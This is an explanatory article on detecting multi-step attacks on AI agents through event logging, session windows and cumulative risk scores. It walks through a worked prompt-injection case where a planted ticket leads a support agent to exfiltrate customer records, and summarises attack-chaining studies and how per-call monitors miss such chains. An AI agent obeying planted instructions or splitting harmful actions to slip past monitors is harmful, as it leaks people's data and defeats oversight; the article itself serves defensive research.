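# Detecting multi-step attacks on AI agents with state machines and session-based event correlation

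## Why checking one action at a time misses some attacks

Some attacks on AI agents consist entirely of actions that look acceptable individually, so the more common controls, which examine one action at a time, can miss them. To detect these attacks, defenders record what an agent does and look for harm in the order and combination of its actions. Their two main techniques are older than AI agents. A finite state machine is a model that moves between a fixed set of states as actions arrive, and it can raise an alert when it reaches a state that represents an attack. Event correlation links separate records from the same piece of work so that one rule can apply to all of them.

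### Agents, tools and planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is an outside function that a developer has connected to the model, such as a database search or a mail sender. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments. Arguments are the values the agent fills in, such as a search term, a file name, or a recipient. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

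Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. A developer puts a database or a mail system behind an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can then use it. The model normally decides which tool to call and when.

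Language models cannot reliably tell whether an instruction comes from the people they work for or from the material they read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user typing instructions into the application, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a web page, document or email and the user is the victim.

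An attacker may want an agent to exfiltrate data, which means moving it to a place or person not entitled to it. An attacker may also want privilege escalation, which means gaining access rights beyond those granted for the task, as when an agent with ordinary rights finds an administrator's password in a file and logs in with it. Brodt and colleagues cite three preconditions for exfiltration, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "Lethal Trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that answers customers' messages needs all three to do its job.

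### Four permitted calls

For example, an agent that handles customer-service tickets for a shop might have four tools from its owner and use each of them once in one morning.

| Time | Tool call | What happens | Why the call is acceptable by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | read_ticket | The agent opens a ticket that contains planted instructions | Reading tickets is its job |
| 09:01 | query_customers | It retrieves the customer records | It has read access to the customer database |
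| 09:02 | write_file | It saves the records to a file in its working folder | It may write files there |
| 09:20 | send_email | It sends the file to an outside address | Customers have outside addresses, and it writes to them all day |

By 09:21 a stranger has the customer list, and every call was within the agent's rights.

A per-call check evaluates each tool call without considering the calls before it. If the four calls are c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, the check computes a verdict f(cᵢ), allow or deny, from one call and a policy fixed in advance. The simplest version compares the tool's name with a list. The current MCP specification makes this easy because it puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a gateway can authorise the call without opening the body, which contains the arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release post of 28 July). The same release removed protocol-level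 sessions, so a gateway of this kind receives the four calls as unrelated requests unless somebody adds the connection.

More thorough per-call checks may look for suspicious patterns in the arguments or ask a second language model for an opinion. A person can also review each call, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But if the approval window shows one call at a time, the person at 09:20 sees an email with an attachment and will object only if they remember the query from 09:01.

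The owner could tighten the policy enough for a per-call check to catch this attack, but any check that strict would also block some of the agent's ordinary work. A ban on mail to outside addresses would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped every reply to a customer. A better check would open the attachment and find the customer records in it, though some legitimate replies also contain customer records, such as an order history the customer asked for. A cap on the number of rows per query would have helped too, but it would block legitimate large queries. The email is harmful because of where the file came from and why the agent is sending it, and the call contains neither piece of information.

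A harmless request can produce the same four calls as the attack. On another morning, a manager files a ticket asking for the customer list to be exported and sent to an outside firm that prints the shop's catalogue. The agent reads the ticket at 09:00, queries the database at 09:01, writes the file at 09:02 and emails it at 09:20. The calls have the same kinds of arguments as in the attack, and the recipient is equally unfamiliar.

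The function f has to return the same verdicts on both mornings, since its inputs are the same. A detector with memory instead computes g(c₁, …, cᵢ), a verdict on the latest call given all the calls before it. It can single out the few emails that follow a retrieval of the whole customer base and leave the hundreds of ordinary replies alone. But if it uses only the names and order of the tools, it also gives the attack and its twin the same verdict. Telling them apart requires checking who wrote the ticket and whether that person had the right to ask, and the detector can use the sequence of calls to select the cases worth checking.

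### What the success figures measure

Two figures from very different kinds of study recur in arguments for sequence-based detection: chained tool attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, and 21 of 36 documented attacks crossed four or more stages. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026), for example, cites both to motivate its design for a sequence detector.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, first released in September 2025) tested Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, in which a series of tool calls each look harmless but together do damage. It ran 483 cases in simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work, on eight models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, Mistral-Small and Magistral-Small). For GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the attack success rate, or the share of cases in which the agent fully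 carried out the harmful goal, was 87.4% at the first attempt and 93.4% by the third. The mean across all eight models by the third attempt was 91.2%, and only Magistral-Small, at 77.8%, was below 90%. Li and colleagues attribute its lower rate to lack of ability, since it seldom refused. None of the models is newer than mid-2025, so the figures don't show how often the models of late 2026 would comply.

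Some features of the set-up probably raise the rate. The attacker typed to the agent as its user, so the test covers direct misuse. Li and colleagues left indirect injection, the kind in the customer-service example, to later work. They also wrote the earlier steps into the conversation history beforehand, so the live agent decided only on the last step. GPT-4.1 both generated the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, and each result comes from a single run.

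To test whether the sequence matters, Li and colleagues sent the agent only the final request in 390 of the cases. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The earlier steps therefore added about 22 percentage points, but the agents often complied without them, and most of the successes did not depend on them. The judge model rated only 1% of the final requests as looking harmful when sent alone. This finding may be more useful to a defender, because it suggests that a filter reading only the last request would have had little evidence of an attack.

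Li and colleagues also tested attacks on GPT-4.1 using real tools, a file server and a web browser reached through MCP, without letting the attacker see the environment. On 32 matched tasks, the success rate dropped to 35.5% with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. They consider this closer to what an outsider could achieve. A success rate of about a third is well below nine in ten, but it is still far too high for a system with access to customer data.

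Li and colleagues tried instructing the agent to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call. The first-attempt attack success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it was back at 86.7%. The most durable defence they tried, a set of guidelines distilled from earlier attacks, left the final rate at 78.1%. They tested no monitor outside the agent, whether per-call or sequence-based. They have a good argument that access-control lists would let these chains through, since such lists evaluate each call in isolation, but they did not measure this.

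The second number comes from a review by Brodt and colleagues of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, including attacks on Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google Assistant. They sorted the cases by how many of seven stages each passed through: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control (the attacker's continuing remote direction of the agent), lateral movement to other systems, and action on the objective. They did not run a common test on any model. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt published the first version, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, on 14 January 2026; the count here is from the later, expanded version.

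That count is often cited, but Brodt and colleagues report it inconsistently. They give "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction, while the rows of their incident table add up to 22. The table's total for 2025–2026 alone is 15, which may explain the figure in the introduction. None of the table's three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. The increase seems clear enough, though these are prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and researchers publish what is new.

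For a defender who watches tool calls, it matters more that a stage is a phase of an attack and need not correspond to any call. In this scheme, "initial access" is the arrival of the planted text, and "privilege escalation" means jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse), not gaining access rights. An attack could pass through four stages and leave one tool call in the log, whereas the customer-service theft takes four calls and perhaps two or three stages. The 21 of 36 is therefore decent evidence that attacks have become longer operations with several points at which a defender might notice them, but neither it nor the STAC figure measures the share of attacks that per-call checks miss.

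### Describing the attack or describing the job

A defender who checks sequences of actions has to specify what to look for or have software learn it. One strategy is to describe attacks. For the shop, a description might be retrieving many customer records, then writing them to a file, then sending the file to an outside address. Any sequence that matches raises an alert. These alerts are easy to explain because each one identifies the attack it matched, and ordinary ticket work never triggers them. However, this strategy misses attacks that the defender didn't think to describe, such as a thief getting the data out by a different route.

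The alternative is to describe permitted behaviour and look for departures from it. The shop's agent normally reads a ticket, looks up the one customer who wrote it, and replies to that customer. The theft departs from this at 09:01, when the query covers all customers, and again at 09:20, when the recipient is not the person on the ticket. Both departures can be detected without anyone having foreseen the attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives a short example of such a description in a benchmark that ties each test scenario to a written policy. The policy for its customer-support agent allows answering questions about products, orders and accounts, and prohibits revealing internal systems, executing code or sharing credentials. The benchmark uses these policies to decide which scenarios count as violations, not to detect attacks. The drawback of this approach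 is that legitimate work changes too, so the first refund campaign or the first new tool also triggers an alert that somebody has to deal with.

The manager's export triggers both kinds of detector because it matches the attack description step for step and is not what a support agent normally does. A defender can add an exception, such as allowing exports when the ticket comes from a manager's account, but the detector then needs a trustworthy record of who filed the ticket, which cannot be determined from the four tool names alone.

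### Alerting and blocking

Whichever description a defender uses, the detector can respond to a match by alerting someone after the call has run, or by holding the call and deciding whether to let it run. In the customer-service example, the data have gone no further than the agent's own folder as of 09:02. A detector that holds the send_email call at 09:20 prevents the loss, while one that reads the log at 09:25 tells the owner which customers to notify.

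Companies commonly send security records to a central log system and search for connections there. Azarafrooz objects that by the time such a search finds anything, "the attack has already landed". David Mytton, chief executive of the security vendor Arcjet, similarly argues in SC Media's *Why context rules in the AI era* that an audit can explain a past failure but cannot stop a current one. Mytton has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is hard to dispute for exfiltration, since nobody can recall a customer list once it is out. A late alert may be enough for a change that the owner can reverse, such as a wrongly edited record.

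To block an action, the detector must decide while the agent waits, using only the actions so far, and its mistakes disrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong. If it only raises an alert about the manager's export, an analyst spends a few minutes reading a ticket. If it blocks the export, the catalogue firm gets no list until somebody intervenes, and after a few such mornings the owner may well switch the rule off. A defender can combine the two, as Narayan and colleagues do in their design, where some rules block the pending call and others only send a warning to a person. The shop, for example, could hold outside emails that carry a file made from a bulk query, and only log the bulk query itself.

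## Turning agent actions into events a detector can read

To hold an outside email that carries a file made from a bulk query, the shop's detector needs the number of records the query returned, the file they went into, and the email's recipient. It gets these facts from events, which are time-stamped records of single agent actions, with fields such as the tool, its arguments and its result. Software has to capture each action, write it in a common format and label it before any rule can apply, and a mistake at any of these steps carries through to the rules.

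### Where to record

A defender can record an agent's actions in the agent's framework (the software that runs the model's loop), at a proxy between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system.

The framework handles the user's request, the model's output and every tool call, so a recorder there has the most context. It can note which ticket the agent was working on when it queried the database. But every framework works differently. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes recorders for five open-source frameworks and uses their records to reconstruct security incidents. LangGraph, Goose and Microsoft Agent Framework give each tool call an identifier, which lets a recorder match a result to its request. TaskWeaver and Agent Zero don't, so the recorder had to generate one. A framework recorder also captures only what passes through the framework. If a tool starts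 another program, the framework receives the output but no record of what the program did.

Narayan and colleagues chose a proxy for ChainWatch. A proxy relays every MCP message, so it can block a call, and it can copy each call and response without changing the model, the application or the servers. But it doesn't normally receive the user's original request, and calls to tools built into the framework never reach it. If the shop's write_file is a built-in tool, a proxy would record only three of the four calls in the theft.

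A recorder in the operating system captures the programs that start, the files they open and the network connections they make, regardless of what the agent logs. Sysdig, a security vendor that sells such a recorder, claims that each action an agent logs involves about seven processes (running programs), according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. This is an early figure given without a method, and the ratio must depend heavily on the work, because an agent that compiles software starts far more programs than one that answers tickets. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system. That is a good reason to keep a second record, at least for actions on the company's own machines. If the shop uses a hosted mail service, though, the operating system records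 only an encrypted connection to the mail company, and the recipient's address appears only in the framework's or the proxy's record.

A recorder in the framework is probably enough for the shop, whose agent has four narrow tools. If an agent can run arbitrary commands, the detector also needs the operating system's record.

### A minimal event

Ten fields are enough to describe the theft:

| Field | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
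|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:00 | 09:01 | 09:02 | 09:20 |
| Session | ticket 4417 | ticket 4417 | ticket 4417 | ticket 4417 |
| Agent | support agent | support agent | support agent | support agent |
| User | outside customer | outside customer | outside customer | outside customer |
| Credential | ticket-system key | database key, read only | local file account | mail key |
| Tool | read_ticket | query_customers | write_file | send_email |
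| Arguments | ticket number | all customers | customers.csv, records | outside address, customers.csv |
| Result | ticket text | every customer record | file saved | mail accepted |
| Parent event | none | e1 | e2 | e3 |
| Data source | customer's own text | customer database | result of e2 | file from e3 |

The user field records the person the agent is working for, here whoever filed the ticket. On the morning of the manager's export, it contains a staff account, the difference that the tool names could not show. The credential field records the key or account that authorises the call. It is separate from the user field because privilege escalation can appear as a change of credential while the user stays the same.

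The parent event is the one that led to this one, and the data source is where the content came from. These can differ. For example, an agent may query a database because of a ticket, but the records come from the database. The data source is the hardest field to fill in, because a model copies text from one call to the next without recording its origin.

Ying and colleagues use a larger schema of 13 event types, with separate events for the request and the result of an action. The two events share a call identifier, and the action has one of five statuses: attempted, executed, failed, blocked or unknown. Investigators need this distinction because a request to send the customer list does not prove that the list went out. When Ying and colleagues removed the step that joins requests to results, the share of unsupported claims in their incident reports rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 3.6%.

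### What the current standards leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, publishes conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a link to a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code as coding agents that already export OpenTelemetry data, though the last two rely mainly on metrics and log events.

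The default record would give a detector little information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the operation's name on a tool-execution span and recommends the tool's name and, if available, a call identifier. The arguments and the result are opt-in. The span has no field of its own for session, agent, user or credential. Spans for model calls include a conversation identifier if the software has one, and Axiom, a logging software vendor, documents an agent identifier on the spans for whole agent runs. A detector can recover both identifiers by following the links between spans, but it needs another source for the user and the credential.

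With these defaults, the shop's log of the theft contains four tool names, their timestamps and the links between the calls. It omits the size of the query, the name of the file and the email's recipient, so the email at 09:20 looks like any other reply to a customer.

OpenTelemetry leaves content out because arguments and results often contain private data. If the shop records the full result of query_customers, a thief could steal the customer list from the log. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting a reference in the span. A detector that blocks calls would then have to fetch the content while the agent waits. The shop could instead compute a few facts when it records each call, such as the number of rows and whether the address is outside the company, and discard the rest. These facts are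 enough for the shop's rule, although an investigator may later want the details.

These conventions still have the status "Development" and could change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The requirement levels given here come from the text before the move.

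MCP doesn't fill the gap. Narayan and colleagues write that its specification doesn't require audit logging of tool calls. That is true of the November 2025 revision, the latest when their literature review ended in April 2026, although it says clients "SHOULD" log tool usage for audit purposes (Model Context Protocol (2025)). In such documents, SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a client can follow the revision without keeping a log. A client that does keep one may record very little. Bishop Fox, a security firm, demonstrates this on a practice MCP server that writes a bare default log alongside a proper audit trail.

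The July 2026 revision of MCP dropped protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol (2026)). A log that omits arguments therefore also omits the handle. OpenTelemetry's list of MCP fields includes a session identifier, but the revised protocol no longer supplies a value for it. The revision also deprecates MCP's Logging feature, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes, but that feature carries a server's own messages to the client and was never an audit trail of tool calls.

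### From tool names to classes and labels

A rule that names query_customers works only for this shop. Other companies have tools called get_contacts or crm_search that do the same thing, and with thousands of MCP servers in use, nobody can write a rule for every name. Defenders therefore normalise the events by translating each tool name into one of a few classes. Narayan and colleagues use five classes (read, write, execute, network and configure) for one part of their 20-feature description of a call.

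Argument names need the same treatment. Goose and LangGraph store a file's path in differently named fields, which Ying and colleagues map to a single field. Someone has to declare for each framework that "filename" and "path" mean the same thing, because the match is not inferred automatically.

A class identifies the kind of action but not whether it is harmful, since saving a report and overwriting a protected file are both writes. Labels add some of the missing information, and the labels for sensitive data, untrusted source and outside destination are especially useful for detecting exfiltration. In the customer-service theft, e1 becomes a read from an untrusted source, e2 a read of sensitive data, e3 a write of sensitive data, and e4 a network action that sends sensitive data to an outside destination. The shop can now write its rule as "a sensitive read, then a network action to an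 outside destination", and the rule will still work after a developer renames the tools.

A single wrong label can also make the rule fail. If the table of tools doesn't mark query_customers as sensitive, the rule never reaches its first step, so no later event can trigger an alert. If the table lists the shop's catalogue printer as an inside address, a thief's mail to that address raises no alert. If the shop forgets to list its own second mail domain as inside, staff mail sent there after a bulk query triggers false alerts.

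How a tool is classified can determine whether ChainWatch blocks an attack. In one of its worked examples, an attacker uses a banking agent to add a payee and transfer money to it. Narayan and colleagues assign transfer_funds to the network class, so their rule for a read followed by a transmission would match and block the transfer. A bank could just as reasonably classify the transfer as a write to its ledger. The blocking rule would then not match, and ChainWatch would only issue a warning about the previous call.

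Measured error rates are scarce. Ying and colleagues sorted actions into five similar families (code execution, file writes, external sends, database queries and privileged tools). On 120 human-labelled cases, their software assigned the right family to the decisive action 91.7% of the time, and 83.3% on the worst of the five frameworks. Some of these errors may come from picking the wrong action as the decisive one. If the 91.7% rate applied independently to each step of a four-step rule, all four classes would be right only about 71% of the time (0.917⁴). The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a table that assigns a tool to the wrong class does so every time. A rule will therefore tend to work always for some tools and never for others. A defender can find such errors by running each tool once in a test and checking the event it produces.

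The defender should assign the labels, not the tool. An MCP server can attach annotations that describe how its tools behave, but the June 2025 revision of the MCP specification, in Glama's copy, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Narayan and colleagues add that a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it. Each label should therefore apply to one version of a definition, and the defender should review the tool again after any change.

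### When one tool can do everything

Suppose the shop's developer replaces the four tools with a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. One command can read a file, another can send it to a website, and a third can change who has access to it, but all three events have the same tool name. If the defender assigns the shell to the execute class, the rule for a sensitive read followed by a network action never matches, because the log contains no read or network events. If the defender assigns it to all five classes, almost any two commands match the rule.

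One remedy is to parse the command. The recorder splits it into programs and arguments, looks up each program in a table, and writes a separate event for each part. A command that copies a file and then uploads it produces a write event and a network event. Parsing happens before the command runs, so a detector can still block it. But if the command runs a saved script or a short program the agent wrote, the command text contains only the file's name, so the recorder also has to find and read the file.

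Recording each process recovers much of this, because the operating system reports every program the script starts. The recorder links these reports to the tool call by tracing which process started which. It also has to record which files are opened and which connections are made, since a single program can read the customer list and send it without starting another. If Sysdig's ratio is roughly right, though, a hundred tool calls produce about seven hundred process records, most of them for routine helper programs, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

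Ying and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the difficulty. Their software scored lowest on TaskWeaver, whose agents work by writing code. It got every required part of the diagnosis right in 79.2% of TaskWeaver cases, compared with 85.8% across all five frameworks, but with 24 cases per framework, the gap is fewer than two cases.

A browser tool has the same problem, and process records help less. The browser is already running when the agent clicks a button, and it uses an encrypted connection both to read pages and to submit forms. The recorder has to work inside the browser, where it can note the address of each page, whether the agent sent data or only fetched it, and which fields the agent filled in.

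### Missing and unordered records

Some events never reach the log. The recorder may cover only certain tools, a process may crash before it writes, or the operator may keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling does little harm when the goal is to find slow software, but an operator who keeps one trace in ten will, on average, have no record of nine attacks in ten.

Ying and colleagues leave gaps in the log visible. If a result is missing, their software never treats the action as successful. If an event refers to a parent that isn't in the log, the broken link stays in the record, and if the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, the software gives none. If e3 were missing from the log of the theft, the email would still refer to it as its parent, so an analyst could tell that something happened between the query and the email. But Ying and colleagues acknowledge that no check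 of this kind can reveal an action that left no record and no reference.

Records can also arrive in the wrong order, because clocks on different machines disagree and an agent may make several calls at once. If the shop's agent works on two tickets at the same time, a log sorted by time mixes an ordinary lookup for one customer with the theft in progress on the other ticket. Ying and colleagues therefore don't infer an event's parent from event order, matching tool names or similar text. They accept only links that the framework or its recorder has declared. Agent Zero is a partial exception, because its recorder uses the previous event as the parent when nothing better is available.

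MCP now documents a way to carry such a link between machines. A client can put a "traceparent" value in a request's metadata (Model Context Protocol). This value contains one identifier for the trace and another for the operation that made the request. If the client and the server both record it, a detector can join their events even when the two machines' clocks are minutes apart.

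## Grouping events into sessions and scoring what happens in them

Even when every event is correctly labeled and linked to its parent, a detector needs a way to group events for evaluation and a limit on how long it keeps them. The shop's agent makes calls continuously, and no detector can hold all of them in memory for every rule. Engineers who process web logs and advertising records faced the same problem earlier, and they divided the endless stream into finite groups called windows. A detector can then apply a rule to each window or keep a running score for it.

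### Four kinds of window

*The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes the system Google built for such streams. It distinguishes windows by the rule that opens and closes them, and that rule determines whether the four calls of the customer-list theft fall in the same window.

| Window | Opens | Closes | Effect on the theft (09:00 to 09:20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbling, 15 minutes | At fixed clock times, such as 09:00 and 09:15 | When the next one opens | The email is in a separate window |
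| Sliding, 30 minutes | Every 5 minutes | 30 minutes after it opened | Two of the overlapping windows contain all four calls |
| Count-based, 10 events | With the first event after the last group | At the tenth event | The calls stay together unless other calls fill the group first |
| Session, 15-minute gap | With the first event after a pause | After 15 minutes with no event | The email is in a separate window |

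A 30-minute tumbling window would hold the whole theft, but only because the theft began on the hour. If the same calls ran from 09:20 to 09:40, the 09:30 boundary would split them between two windows. Sliding windows overlap, so at least one always contains the whole sequence if the sequence lasts no longer than the window's length minus the step between windows, here 30 − 5 = 25 minutes.

A count-based window holds a fixed number of calls (ten in ChainWatch), however far apart they are in time. An 18-minute pause therefore has no effect on it, but other work in between does, because each call takes up a place.

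Session windows have no fixed length. Akidau and colleagues build them by giving each event its own window, which runs from the event's time to the end of the permitted gap, and then merging windows that overlap. With a 15-minute gap, the windows for the ticket, the query and the file end at 09:15, 09:16 and 09:17, and they merge into one session from 09:00 to 09:17. The email at 09:20 starts a new session. A rule for a bulk query followed by an outside email then raises no alert, because the two events are in different sessions. With a 30-minute gap, the first session stays open until 09:32, so the email is in the same session as the call to query_customers.

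An 18-minute pause isn't even strange. An agent may be waiting for a slow tool or for somebody to approve the next step.

### Late events

A record can reach the detector well after the action it describes. Akidau and colleagues therefore separate event time, when the action happened, from processing time, when the system handles the record. The system judges whether a period of event time is complete using a watermark, an estimate of the event time up to which all records have arrived. The watermark can advance too soon, so that a record with an earlier event time arrives after it has passed, and a single slow record can delay the watermark for the whole system.

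Suppose the agent reopened customers.csv at 09:10, but the record of this arrives at 09:40. By then, a detector with a 15-minute gap has put the query and the email in separate sessions. The late record falls eight minutes after the file was written and ten minutes before the email, so including it would merge the two sessions. According to its *Windows* documentation, the open-source stream processor Apache Flink can merge sessions this way but drops late events by default. To keep them, the operator has to set an allowed lateness, during which Flink holds the old window in memory, or send late events to a separate stream.

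A detector that blocks calls cannot wait for a window to end. By default, Flink computes a window's result once the watermark passes the window's end. For the theft with a 30-minute gap, that is 09:50 at the earliest, half an hour after the customer list left. The detector needs a provisional result at every call. Akidau and colleagues allow for this with triggers, which are rules that set when a window produces output. The detector also has to keep the window's contents after each result, because discarding them, which is one of the available settings, would make it evaluate every call alone again.

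*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors for ordinary computers handle time, points out that a late record that only adds true facts leaves a provisional positive finding intact, but can overturn one based on a count or on something's absence. For example, if the detector has matched a query followed by an email, another record won't undo the match. But if it has flagged an export because the log shows no manager's approval, the record of that approval may still arrive.

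Inaccurate clocks also cause errors. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. A ten-second error hardly affects a 15-minute gap, but it can ruin a rule that counts calls within a five-second window if the records come from several machines.

### What a longer window costs

A longer window can span the 18-minute pause, but it uses more memory. Flink stores a copy of each event for every window that contains it. Windows of 30 minutes that start every 5 minutes need six copies of each event, and one-day windows that start every second, which Flink's documentation advises against, would need 86,400. A rule that uses only a total can store one number per window instead, but a rule that checks which file went to which address needs the events themselves.

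Longer windows also produce more pairings by chance. If an agent makes *a* bulk queries per day and sends *b* outside emails per hour, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of emails that follow a query within *W* hours is *a* × *b* × *W* per day. With four queries per day and five emails per hour, a 30-minute window gives 10 chance pairs per day, and an eight-hour window gives 160. All of them match a rule that requires only a query followed by an email.

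Session windows can grow much longer than their gap, because every new event extends them. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 calls an hour at random times, day and night, and the detector groups all of them together. A 15-minute pause occurs about once in seven and a half hours, and a 30-minute pause about once in six weeks. (For calls at rate λ and a gap *g*, the average wait is e^(λg)/λ.) The 30-minute gap that kept the theft's steps linked would put a month's work in one session on this busier stream. The operator can set a maximum session length, but that brings back a fixed boundary.

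No practical window length covers every attack. Heinzl and Nissl note that patient intruders spread their activity over days or weeks, so the evidence falls into different windows, and linking separate sessions requires other methods.

### What to group by

Before a detector applies any window, it has to group the events by a key, such as the ticket number. Flink accepts any field of the event as a key and gives each value its own windows. The theft looks quite different under each of the four obvious keys.

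| Key | What it joins | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or ticket | All calls made for one request | A task that continues under another ticket |
| Agent | Calls for every ticket the agent handles | A task that one agent hands to another |
| User | All requests from one account | One person's work under two accounts |
| Credential | Everything done with one key, by any agent | A task that needs several keys |

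Grouping by credential would not help here because each call in the theft used a different credential, so the detector would get four groups of one call each. Grouping by agent keeps the calls together but mixes them with other people's tickets, so the detector pairs a bulk query for the accounts department with the next reply to a customer. Grouping by user works for the theft because the outside customer's account is on all four events. However, a staff account that files dozens of requests a day would also produce chance pairs.

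The ticket is probably the best grouping key for the shop. It keeps the theft in one group and excludes everyone else's work, so the shop can use a long gap. But grouping by ticket depends on an identifier that neither OpenTelemetry nor MCP guarantees. The shop could also run a second grouping by credential, for example to count how many agents use the database key in an hour. Each additional grouping needs its own memory.

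### Adding up signals

The simplest session rule sets a limit on a count, such as three denied calls or 1,000 customer records, and alerts when the session exceeds it. A cumulative score combines different signals by adding up points for each one. Suppose the shop assigns 3 points to a bulk query, 1 to a file of sensitive data and 3 to an outside email, and sets the alert at 5. The theft reaches 3 points at 09:01, 4 at 09:02 and 7 at 09:20, so the email triggers the alert.

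A plain sum never falls, and a long session will eventually reach any threshold through ordinary work. The usual remedy is decay, which reduces old points as time passes:

R_new = R_old × 2^(−Δt/h) + w

Here Δt is the time since the last event, w is the weight of the new one, and h is the half-life, the time in which old points lose half their value. The detector stores only one number and one timestamp per session. With a half-life of 30 minutes, the theft scores 5.6 at the email and still raises the alert. With a half-life of 10 minutes, it scores 4.1 and doesn't. Decay avoids the sudden cutoff at the end of a window, but the designer still has to guess how slow an attack may be.

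Repeated signals can also cause false alarms. Under these weights, two outside emails on one ticket within 17 minutes pass 5 points, so a customer who quickly asks a follow-up question would set off the alert. The shop could count each kind of signal once per session, but then it couldn't distinguish one bulk query from twenty.

### ClawSentry

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a session score with several other controls. It is an open-source gateway for four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Kimi CLI and Gemini CLI) that holds each action until it decides whether to allow it, block it or defer it for further review. It mainly targets malicious skills. Skills are third-party packages of instructions and scripts that an agent installs. ClawSentry inspects a skill before its first use and then monitors the agent's actions.

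It rates each action on six scales. Three concern the action itself: the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of the target and the danger of the command. The others are the session's recent risk (D₄), the trust placed in the agent (D₅) and signs of prompt injection (D₆). With the settings used in the tests, the score is

S = (0.40 × max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + 0.25 × D₄ + 0.15 × D₅) × (1 + 0.70 × D₆/3)

and the action counts as medium risk from 0.50, high from 1.20 and critical from 1.80. Taking the maximum of the first three scales avoids counting one dangerous effect several times because the tool, the target and the command all point to it.

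D₄ reflects recent activity in the session. It is the larger of two signals, the number of recent high-risk events and a measure of unusual call rates. In the tests, ClawSentry stopped counting high-risk events after 300 seconds. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set D₄ to 2, while 20 calls to one tool or 60 calls in total within a minute set it to at least 1. An action rated 2 on the first three scales, with no other factors raising its score, scores 0.80 and is medium risk. During a burst that sets D₄ to 2, the same action scores 1.30 and is high risk.

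These settings suit coding agents, which can do a lot of damage in a few seconds. They wouldn't help detect the theft at the shop. Even if ClawSentry rated the bulk query as high risk, the event would expire at 09:06, and four calls in 20 minutes are far below every rate threshold. Operators can change all of these settings.

ClawSentry settles clear cases with fixed shortcuts before it computes the score. It rates an action as critical if it is a recognised dangerous command or uses a dangerous tool on credentials or system files. It rates a plain read of an ordinary working file as low risk unless there are signs of injection. Other shortcuts cover a disabled capability in another form, an exact repeat of something already denied, and code from an untrusted skill that is set to run later. Depending on the configuration, these keep an earlier decision in force or trigger closer review.

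Uncertain actions go to a second level, which applies 25 attack patterns and asks a language model for one judgement. This level can raise the risk freely, but it can lower it only with a separately validated clearance for that action. Actions that are still uncertain go to a third level, where a model investigates over several turns, using read-only tools to look through the session's history. If a model fails to answer, the first level's decision stands, and an action that needed review stays blocked.

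Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on five combinations of agent and model. On SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 cases with malicious skills, they measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's legitimate task.

| Agent and model | Attack success, undefended | With ClawSentry | Task success, undefended | With ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 12.5% | 38.7% | 25.7% |
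| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 15.0% | 42.6% | 30.1% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 12.4% | 37.4% | 23.1% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2% | 9.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 10.2% | 31.0% | 16.3% |

Wang and colleagues took the undefended figures from the benchmark's publishers rather than running those tests again. They also excluded runs with technical failures, which left 121 of the 155 cases for GLM-5.1. The reduction is too large and too consistent for these choices to explain it. In a second benchmark, SkillInject, attacks hidden in legitimate tasks succeeded 27.7–53.9% of the time without ClawSentry and 2.6–14.3% with it.

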